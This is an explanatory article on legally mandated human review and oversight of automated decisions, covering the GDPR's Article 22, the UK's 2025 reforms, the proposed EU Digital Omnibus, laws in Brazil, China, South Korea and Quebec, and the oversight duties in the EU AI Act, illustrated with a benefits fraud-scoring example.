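# Mandatory human review of automated decisions and the responsibility of the human overseer

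## What is human review of an automated decision, and why require it?

Human review of an automated decision means that a person checks what a computer system has produced about someone (a score, a recommendation, a refusal) and can confirm it, change it or stop it. Many laws require such review for decisions about loans, jobs, benefits, medical care or liberty. An overseer is anyone whose task is to watch, check, correct or stop an automated system. A reviewer is an overseer who checks individual decisions and can override the system's output, which means replacing it with a different decision. Two recurring questions are whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes and whether it is fair to blame them for mistakes that go uncorrected.

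### Four arrangements

Suppose a benefits agency scores every new claim for fraud risk, from 0 to 100. A claimant who has moved three times in a year and appears to have two employers scores 87, and the agency refuses the claim. In fact, the two employers are one firm that the records list under two spellings, and the moves followed a flood, which the claim form had no place to report.

A human could have been involved in that refusal in four ways. If the system only gives advice, a caseworker reads the file, sees the 87 beside it and decides. Under approval, the system drafts the refusal and an official must confirm it before the letter goes out, so the official starts from the system's answer and may never open the file. Under monitoring, the letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches the refusal rate, checks a sample and can halt the system or pull out a case, but the supervisor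 will probably never see this claim. Under review on complaint, nobody reviews the decision until the claimant objects, perhaps weeks after the rent fell due, so it helps only people who know that they can object and manage to do so.

Engineers and lawyers often classify these arrangements by the human's relation to a "loop". A human in the loop takes part in the decision, a human on the loop oversees a process that decides by itself, and a process with humans off the loop runs without them. Advice and approval put the human in the loop and monitoring puts the human on it, but review on complaint does not fit well into any of these categories. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses a wider definition, under which the human in the loop is anyone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". This includes many people whom others would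 place on the loop, and arguably a reviewer who hears a complaint before the decision takes effect. It deliberately includes people who achieve nothing, because Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers regularly put humans into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. European and UK data protection law instead distinguishes decisions that are solely automated, meaning that no human had a meaningful part in them. An official who approves every refusal without reading it is therefore in the loop under the wider definition, but the decision may still be solely automated in law.

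### How common such decisions are in the UK

The line between automated decisions and decision support affects the statistics. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws on earlier surveys. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 10%. The ICO does not conclude that automation is rare. The legal term covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, and the figure is low partly because many organisations class their systems as "decision support" instead.

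In finance, 75% of firms reported using AI in 2024, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions, but only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. By November 2025, public bodies had listed more than 100 algorithmic tools on a government register, including risk scoring for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Among businesses that have adopted AI, 84% report that a person does some checking of the output, 67% report significant checking and 2% report none. These figures are self-reported, and a firm can call its checking significant without measuring how many errors its checkers catch.

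According to the ICO, 91% of UK adults are concerned that computers will increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. Legislators cannot tell from this figure what those adults would want the human to do.

### What the human is for

The simplest reason to require human review is that machines make mistakes and someone should correct them. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS that, without human involvement, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, charged people with fraud and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.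 The comparison favours human review, but the two figures describe different cases, and review offers little protection if 44% of fraud findings are still wrong.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers turn to a human in the loop when, in her view, significant evidence shows that automation works well in health care, transport, finance and public administration. Her objection is strongest where the system is already accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong ones (the catch rate) fixes 30. If the same reviewer also changes 4% of the 950 right ones (the false override rate), 38 correct decisions become wrong, and total errors rise from 50 to 58. The case for a correcting reviewer therefore depends less on whether people judge better than machines on average than on whether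 this reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. In the benefit claim, the reviewer would need access to the payroll records, the skill to notice the two spellings and the power to change the result.

An automated system can process its data correctly and still misjudge a person because the data lack the fact that matters. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. To correct such errors, a reviewer has to hear from the person concerned and be free to depart from the general rule, and a records clerk usually can do neither. But if reviewers make an exception for every unusual story, the agency no longer treats like cases alike, which was one of the attractions of the system.

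Some writers would require a human even if the human improved nothing. The legal scholar Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, suggests that being judged by a machine may itself insult a person's integrity and dignity, at least when the person had no reason to expect it. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, read current European data protection law as placing human dignity above technology and economic efficiency. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this view, in which a human presence by itself makes a decision more humane, from a weaker form, in which the human shows respect by doing something useful, such as listening or giving reasons. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has criticized the strong form as "neo-Luddite". Under the strong form, almost any person who gives the claim honest attention could be the reviewer, even one who decides less accurately than the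 machine. Under the weaker form, the reviewer must be able to explain the refusal, and the claimant must be able to respond.

### Someone who answers

The remaining reason is that somebody should be responsible for the outcome, but "responsible" has several meanings. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped bring it about. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame or credit for it, which ordinarily requires some control over what happened and some knowledge of it. They are legally liable if the law imposes a consequence on them, such as damages, a fine or a criminal penalty, and in some fields it does so without any fault. A person with a duty to give an account must explain and defend the decision to a person or body entitled to ask, whether or not anything went wrong.

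The four kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. An official who confirms 300 refusals a day helped to cause this refusal, but it is doubtful that the official deserves blame if the screen showed only the score. A court might hold the agency liable, and a senior manager who never saw the claim might have to explain the scoring to a parliamentary committee.

The same separation appeared in 2017, when the American destroyer USS John McCain hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering without noticing. His order contributed to the collision. The Navy found him at fault and charged him with homicide, while nobody who had developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences, according to the journalists on whom Crootof and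 colleagues rely. The charge does not settle whether he deserved the blame.

Crootof and colleagues accept that a human in the loop can fairly be held responsible if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person is only someone convenient to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related complaint about UK and EU law. It classifies how human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds that the failures are often outside the human's control, and warns against "scapegoating". A powerless reviewer is therefore enough for a legislator who only wants someone to sue, but not for one who wants someone who can fairly be blamed. A legislator who wants an explanation may do better to summon whoever chose the system.

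### Nine roles, and the trap of simply adding a human

Legislators also have other motives, some of them unflattering. Crootof and colleagues give an illustrative list of nine roles that a human in the loop may have. One person often fills several of them at once.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the output to the circumstances, counter bias | An officer who verifies a facial recognition match |
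| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot whose autopilot has put the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept or contest | An official who explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person judged | A decision-maker who hears the person out |
| Accountability | Carry liability or censure | A physician who keeps the final say over a software recommendation |
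| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about automation | An employee whose sign-off ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader who must approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job in human hands | A doctor whose profession resists replacement |
| Interface | Connect people with the system | A tax adviser who enters a client's figures |

The roles call for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs to understand how the system reached it but does not need the power to change it, and someone who absorbs liability may only need to be present. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state which role they intend, since otherwise nobody can design the job or tell whether the person is succeeding at it. Stating the role would also expose some awkward motives.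 A profession that wants to protect its jobs will usually argue that its members catch errors, and that argument rules out the cheaper remedy of demanding a better algorithm.

They mainly warn about what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to an automated system and expect to combine the machine's strength at repetition with the person's grasp of context. The result can just as easily combine their weaknesses. The person slows the machine down and, through bias, makes its decisions less consistent, while the machine works too fast for the person to think. People who work with a machine also tend to accept its output without enough checking (automation bias), and their own skills fade.

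Crootof and colleagues use the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how a failure of the wider system can look like human error. Operators took the actions that uncovered the reactor core, but they were responding to a mechanical failure, their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Replacing the operators would have left the misleading panel in place. Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole arrangement of person, machine and organisation. They point to American railway rules that require designers of certain train control systems to give the operator adequate warning before action is due and timely feedback on what the automation has done and why. They concede that such detailed and costly rules come from industries where failures kill people, and may be harder to justify elsewhere.

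### From the French law of 1978 to the European directive of 1995

The idea of limiting automated judgments of people is older than most of the systems now in use. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of the bill that became the French data protection law of 6 January 1978, set such limits. Article 2 prohibited courts from basing any decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of the same kind could use such processing, but not as their only basis. As worded, the article barred a judge from relying on the profile even in part, while a benefits office could use one if it also had another basis for its decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind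 automated results that an organisation used against them.

Very few countries had such provisions before the European Community adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995, according to Bygrave. He traces Article 15 of the directive to the French law. The article adopted the weaker of the two French rules. It required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or significant effects, rested "solely" on automated processing, and evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave reads "solely" as covering cases where a person "fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome", so the rule would still apply if someone signed off on an output without examining it.

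When the European Commission proposed the forerunner of this article in 1990, it gave two reasons. It wanted people to be able to take part in decisions about them, where institutions might otherwise judge them by their "data shadow" alone. It also feared that computer output looked so objective that "a human decision-maker may attach too much weight" to it. But if officials defer to the machine, a right to have an official involved will not by itself produce a fresh judgment.

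The right was modest in other ways. A state could leave each person to invoke it, so fully automated decisions could continue wherever nobody objected. On Bygrave's reading, a successful objection obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, but not to change them. Article 15(2) also allowed automated decisions in connection with a contract if the organisation granted the person's request or provided safeguards, such as a chance for the person to put their point of view. It also allowed them where a law authorised them and laid down safeguards. FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, looked for court rulings on the article and found none. Article 15's successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* compares the two and argues that Article 22 on its face gives people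 stronger protection.

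## When can a person demand that a human review a decision?

In the European Union, a person can demand human review mainly when no human had a meaningful part in the original decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts solely automated decisions. Where it allows an organisation to make one, it usually gives the person a right to have a human review it afterwards. If an official read and refused a person's claim, the article gives that person no right to a second official, even if the first read the file badly.

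### Article 22 step by step

The article applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing of personal data, and the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly" affects the person. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect because the claimant may be entitled to it by statute. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention as examples of other significant effects. An algorithm's choice of advertisement would normally fall below the threshold. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

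European regulators and the Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds the organisation from the start, so a person does not have to invoke it, even though it is worded as a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise describes current law as a general ban with listed exceptions. The 1995 directive, by contrast, let states leave it to each person to object.

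There are three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Most of the argument has been about the word "necessary" in the contract exception. The European data protection authorities interpreted it strictly in guidelines they revised in 2018, saying that an organisation cannot call automation necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to draw up a shortlist. A bank that receives twenty loan applications a week would struggle to make the same argument. Relying on consent is also difficult, because it must be freely given, and a job applicant who must either agree to automated screening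 or withdraw has little freedom to refuse.

The exceptions are even narrower for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, ethnic origin or trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In either case, the organisation must protect the person's rights.

Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Suppose a lender's system refuses a woman because it has merged her file with that of a namesake who defaulted. She can ask for a human to look at the refusal, explain that the default is not hers, and require the lender to deal with her challenge. The safeguards work best together, because a reviewer who sees only the merged file has no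 reason to doubt it.

These minimum safeguards do not automatically extend to decisions that a statute authorises. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, but Article 22 does not list them. The benefit claimant with the fraud score of 87 would have to check the national benefits legislation to see whether a human must reconsider the refusal. The preamble recommends human intervention in every case, but a preamble only guides interpretation and does not create a duty by itself.

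### What the right leaves out

A person who obtains human review may get the same answer. Article 22 requires the organisation to provide human intervention and to let the person contest the result, but it does not require the reviewer to reach a particular decision or to presume that the machine was wrong.

The reviewer also does not have to be independent. The intervention comes from "the controller", the organisation that determines how and why it uses the data, so the reviewer may work in the department that bought the system or set the cut-off score. The article does not mention the reviewer's training. Under the 2018 guidelines, which partly fill this gap, the reviewer should have the authority and capability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has added. Whether a given check meets that standard is a separate question,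 which also arises when an organisation claims that its original decision was not solely automated.

The decision can stay in force during the review. Under the GDPR's general rules, an organisation has one month to tell people what it has done about a request, and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. A claimant may therefore wait three months for a wrong decision to be corrected.

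Article 22 also does not expressly require an organisation to give reasons for its decision. People can get some explanation through a separate right of access, which covers "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that this right entitles a person to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. Without such an account, an applicant has to guess which fact counted against her, which makes a score hard to contest.

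### The UK's switch to permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted into the UK's version of the GDPR. They have been in force since 5 February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation may now make a significant decision solely by automated means without meeting one of the old Article 22's three exceptions, provided it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and supplies the required safeguards.

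Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement into statute, and the UK regulator has issued draft guidance on that test. Under the article, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B keeps a restriction on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, even in part. Such a decision is lawful only if the person has explicitly consented, or if it serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. Article 22B also stops organisations from basing such decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes, such as preventing crime, for which they can otherwise skip weighing their interests against the person's.

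Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about the solely automated decisions it has taken about them, and must let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a significant effect, and to add to these safeguards. Ministers can therefore change the scope of the right without a new Act, although Parliament has to approve the regulations.

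If the claimant's score of 87 uses no sensitive data, the agency no longer needs, under the change, a statute that specifically authorises automated refusals. But Article 22C itself now gives the claimant a right to human intervention, whichever lawful basis the agency uses. For a claimant seeking a disability benefit, the agency would have to process health data, so the restrictions of Article 22B would apply. The change does not give either claimant an independent reviewer.

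### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the EU rule as well. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would have rewritten the opening of Article 22 to state when organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's explanation that such decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met".

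The exceptions would still have been contract, law and consent, so the new opening alone would have changed little. The larger change was to the necessity requirement, because an organisation could have relied on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. It would only have had to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The bank with twenty applications a week could have automated its refusals, but it would still have had to provide human intervention to any applicant who requested it.

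On 10 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, criticised the package in a joint opinion. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they resisted another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data. That change would have affected automated decisions indirectly, because Article 22 is part of a regulation that covers only personal data.

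The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, at first rejected the change to Article 22. Cyprus, which held the presidency, circulated a draft on 20 February that deleted the change. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the deletion and urged governments to refuse to reopen the issue, because the Commission's version might have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts. *Datenschutz-Reform*, by the German news site netzpolitik.org, also concluded from the draft that fully automated decisions would stay prohibited.

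The deletion lasted less than two months. In April the presidency proposed a reworked amendment, which its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents as a compromise that several governments had requested. The article would keep "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and remain a right of the individual. But the accompanying recital, a paragraph of the preamble, restored the Commission's reading of necessity, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without automation. A further compromise text of 21 May from the Council of the EU (2026) has a recital to the same effect.

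How much this would change is disputed. A lobbying submission to the German government, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), objects that the April amendment is practically indistinguishable from the present Article 22 and fails to make full automation workable. That is plausible for the article alone, but the recital could still matter a good deal in practice because regulators and courts would consult it when a bank claims that automation is necessary. The strict reading of 2018 rests on guidelines, which a later legislative statement could displace.

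The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Neither White's summary of it nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions automated decisions, so it is unclear from them whether the compromise on Article 22 survived. If it did, the Council's version would keep the prohibition and relax the contract exception.

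The European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council announced its own, but should do so in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees appeared in June. It largely preserves an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Once Parliament adopts its position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council and Commission. Until they adopt one, Article 22 applies as enacted in 2016.

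### Brazil, China, South Korea and Quebec

Brazil's data protection law lets people demand a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, but an organisation can use another automated check to carry it out. The law, passed in 2018, originally required a "natural person" to do the review. A presidential measure deleted those words in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but the president vetoed it, arguing that it would burden companies, especially start-ups, and disrupt credit assessment.

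| Place | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Does a human have to be available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Solely automated decisions that affect the person's interests | Review, and information about the criteria within the limits of trade secrecy | No |
| China | Automated decisions with a major influence on the person's rights and interests | An explanation, and refusal of a decision made only by automated means | Not expressly, although a refusal implies some other way of deciding |
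| South Korea | Fully automated decisions that significantly affect rights or duties | An explanation and, outside certain cases, refusal | On a valid refusal, the organisation must drop the decision or redo it with human involvement, unless it has a justified reason not to |
| Quebec | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | The reasons and main factors, correction of the data, and a chance to submit observations | Yes, a staff member in a position to review the decision must be available to receive the observations |

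A second automated check can help when the data are wrong. If the benefit claimant proves that her two employers are one firm, the agency can correct the record and run the score again. But a second check cannot account for the flood that explains her three moves, because the system has no field for it.

The Chinese and South Korean laws let a person refuse an automated decision rather than contest it. South Korea's right does not apply where the organisation relies on consent, a statute or a contract, which cover many of the decisions people would want to refuse. China's law, in force since 2021, leaves open what the organisation must do after a refusal. Quebec's rule, in force since September 2023, has no threshold of significance, so it covers small decisions as well as large ones. It gives the person access to an employee who can change the result, but does not require that employee to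 reconsider it.

### A ban with exceptions, or permission with safeguards?

Supporters of a ban argue that it puts the burden on the organisation before anyone suffers harm. A company has to find an exception, and a public body has to point to a law, so a legislature must already have agreed that a machine may take this kind of decision. Permitting automated decisions with safeguards leaves more to individuals, who must notice the decision, understand it and complain. Liberties, a civil liberties group, fears that the Commission's change to Article 22 would bring more automated decisions and a weaker right to object, and cites the Dutch scandal over welfare payments. People who depend on benefits often struggle to pursue a complaint and cannot take their claim to a competing agency.

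Supporters of permitting automated decisions reply that the ban obstructs useful systems and leaves firms unsure what they may do. The German submission objected even to the Commission's wording about choosing the less intrusive method, because a regulator might ask a firm to consider human decision-making as an alternative, which would bring back the old obstacles. Lobel's argument that automation often works well also supports their case. If a lender's system is more accurate than its loan officers, a rule that steers the lender back to the officers will produce more wrong refusals, and most of the people wrongly refused will never know that the system would have accepted them.

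In an invented example, an agency issues 10,000 automated refusals, and 500 are wrong. Under permission with safeguards, 50 of the 500 people wrongly refused complain, and a careful reviewer corrects 40 of those refusals. Another 200 people who were rightly refused also complain, and the reviewer mistakenly pays 10 of them. Under a ban, officials check every refusal before it goes out. Because they are hurried, they correct only 20% of the wrong refusals, which is 100, and wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 right ones, which is 95. The ban corrects more wrong refusals, but it adds almost as many errors as it removes and requires 10,000 checks instead of 250. If half of the people wrongly refused complained, the same careful reviewer would correct 200 refusals, and permission would then correct more errors than the ban while adding fewer.

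The choice between a ban and permission therefore depends heavily on how many wronged people complain. The UK's duty to tell people about automated decisions helps, but a notice does not give them the time or confidence to complain. The case for a ban is strongest for public benefits and similar decisions, where the person cannot go elsewhere and may be too poor to wait. Permission is easier to defend for a routine contract, when a refused customer can try another supplier and has been told how to object.

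Under both models, an organisation can escape the rules on solely automated decisions by giving a human a meaningful part in the decision, so it may be tempted to claim that someone who merely clicks "confirm" has such a part. The temptation is greater under a ban, because the organisation stands to lose the whole system. Under the UK's permissive model, a firm mostly has to provide notices and a complaints process, but these also cost money, so some temptation remains. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by attaching its oversight duties to high-risk systems, whether or not a human takes the final decision.

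## When must a human oversee the system before it decides?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system whenever it is in use, even if nobody complains about its decisions. It puts duties on the provider, who develops the system and markets it under their own name, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For most decisions about people, these duties start on 2 December 2027. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act gives the affected person no right to a reviewer.

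A system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists the fields of these uses as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second is that the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. The benefits agency's fraud score would be an Annex III use because the agency refuses claims based on it.

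### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

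The article then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its capacities and limits and notice when it behaves oddly. At the benefits agency, they would need to know that the score cannot take account of a flood, and to notice if refusals in one district suddenly doubled. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, so an official would have to know whether 87 means an 87% chance of fraud or a score higher than those of 87% of claimants. They must be able to choose not to use the system in a particular case, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

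The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations to a human decision-maker. This requirement is unusual for a statute, but weak. A warning on the screen and a page in the manual would arguably meet it, even if officials kept accepting every score.

Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do and does not require anyone to approve each decision, so a supervisor who watches the refusal rate and can stop the system may be enough. Article 14 alone would not prevent the letter refusing the claimant with the score of 87 from going out before any official had seen her file, but Article 22 of the GDPR might. A separate article of the AI Act entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but not to a new decision by a human.

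Articles 13 and 15 of the Act require the provider to state the system's accuracy and describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or requires anyone to measure that share. A deployer could therefore know how often the score is wrong without knowing how many of those errors its staff correct.

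### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The list omits time. An official who confirms 300 refusals a day may be competent, trained and authorised to change any of them, but have too little time to examine each one. A regulator could treat time as part of "necessary support", but the article also lets the deployer organise its own staff, and the deployer would no doubt cite that to defend its workloads.

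Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep its logs for at least six months, so an investigator can reconstruct what information an overseer had. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

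Dividing the work between two organisations makes sense because the provider controls the screen and the deployer controls the staff, but when a review fails, both could claim to have done their part. Suppose the official misses the duplicate employer because the screen does not show the payroll records. The agency may have chosen a capable official but be unable to alter the software it bought, while the provider may reply that it instructed officials to check the payroll records separately.

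National authorities can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a benefits agency may face no fine. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on organisations, so the overseer's personal liability depends on other law.

### Two people for each biometric match

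The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies someone by, for instance, comparing a face on camera footage with photographs in a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The log must record who they were. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph.

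A second checker helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9% of false matches. But two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may well be misled by the same resemblance, and if their errors coincided completely, both would still confirm 30%. The rule requires separate verification but does not expressly prohibit the second officer from learning the first one's answer beforehand.

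The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces that benefit from this exception still may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a remote biometric match. A face match that leads to an arrest may therefore need two human checks in one country and one in another. To search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, police also need authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must request it within 48 hours, unless they are making the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

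### How a tool can leave the high-risk class

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some tools built for listed uses from that class. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies where the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, or does preparatory work for an assessment. It also applies to tools that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A program that checks whether a teacher has marked one class more harshly than another might qualify.

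The provider makes this judgement itself, and no official has to agree in advance. The provider must document its reasons before it puts the system on the market, and must register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the reasons.

The exemption gives providers a reason to include a human in name only. Suppose a vendor sells the benefits agency a program that condenses each claimant's documents into a single page. The vendor could hardly call the program preparatory if the page led straight to an automatic refusal, but it has a plausible case if an official reads the page and then makes the assessment, and it can then avoid Article 14 altogether. Yet an official with 300 claims to clear may read only the page, and if the page leaves out the flood, the program has in effect decided the claim. The vendor classifies the program by its intended purpose before any official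 has used it, so it does not take into account how carefully officials read the files.

Several provisions limit this incentive. Most importantly, a system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Fraud scores, credit scores and rankings of job applicants would normally fall into this category, so their providers cannot avoid high-risk status by adding an official who clicks "confirm". A deployer that changes the purpose of an exempt tool so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. A regulator could also argue that the one-page summary does materially influence the outcome. The vendor would answer that the exemption applies if any one of the article's listed conditions is met, and that preparatory work is one of them. Providers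 can therefore still benefit from adding a nominal human reviewer, but mostly for tools that select, summarise or arrange information without evaluating the person.

Human involvement also affects which systems the Act bans. Nobody may use AI to predict, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, that they will commit a crime. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Because the police need their own evidence before they use the system, this condition is harder to meet by having someone merely sign off on its output.

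### What the 2026 amendment changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR.

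The regulation left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but reduced their reach in some areas. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can now limit Article 14 and certain other provisions, but not Article 26, where product safety law gives equivalent or better protection. Machinery has moved to a part of the Act where neither article applies directly. The Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 14 to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028, but the preamble does not list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over. A factory worker who supervises an AI-controlled press may therefore have a stop button even though the AI Act does not require the employer to assign someone trained to use it. Other workplace safety law may impose that duty.

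The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of AI systems previously had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training, so the change matters most for people who work with other systems, including those that Article 6(3) removes from the high-risk class.

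For many existing systems, the wait will extend past the headline dates. A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A bank could apparently buy an unchanged 2026 credit-scoring model in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to assign a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the benefits agency already uses its fraud score, its claimants may have to wait until then.

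### Decisions that only a human may take

Some laws reserve certain decisions for a person instead of requiring a person to oversee the system that makes them. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, does this for health insurance, where insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. An algorithm may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must determine medical necessity after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

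The law therefore specifies who the human is and what they must look at, whereas Article 14 leaves both to the provider and deployer. Its prohibition on algorithms covers only outcomes that hurt the patient, so it seems to allow automatic approvals. These leave clinicians more time for cases where a mistake could deprive someone of treatment. But a clinician can still sign after opening a file for a few seconds, and patients have sued insurers over denials that they say an algorithm effectively made. The law does not cover the many Americans whose employers fund their own health plans, because federal law governs those plans. State regulators can impose penalties, and a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime.

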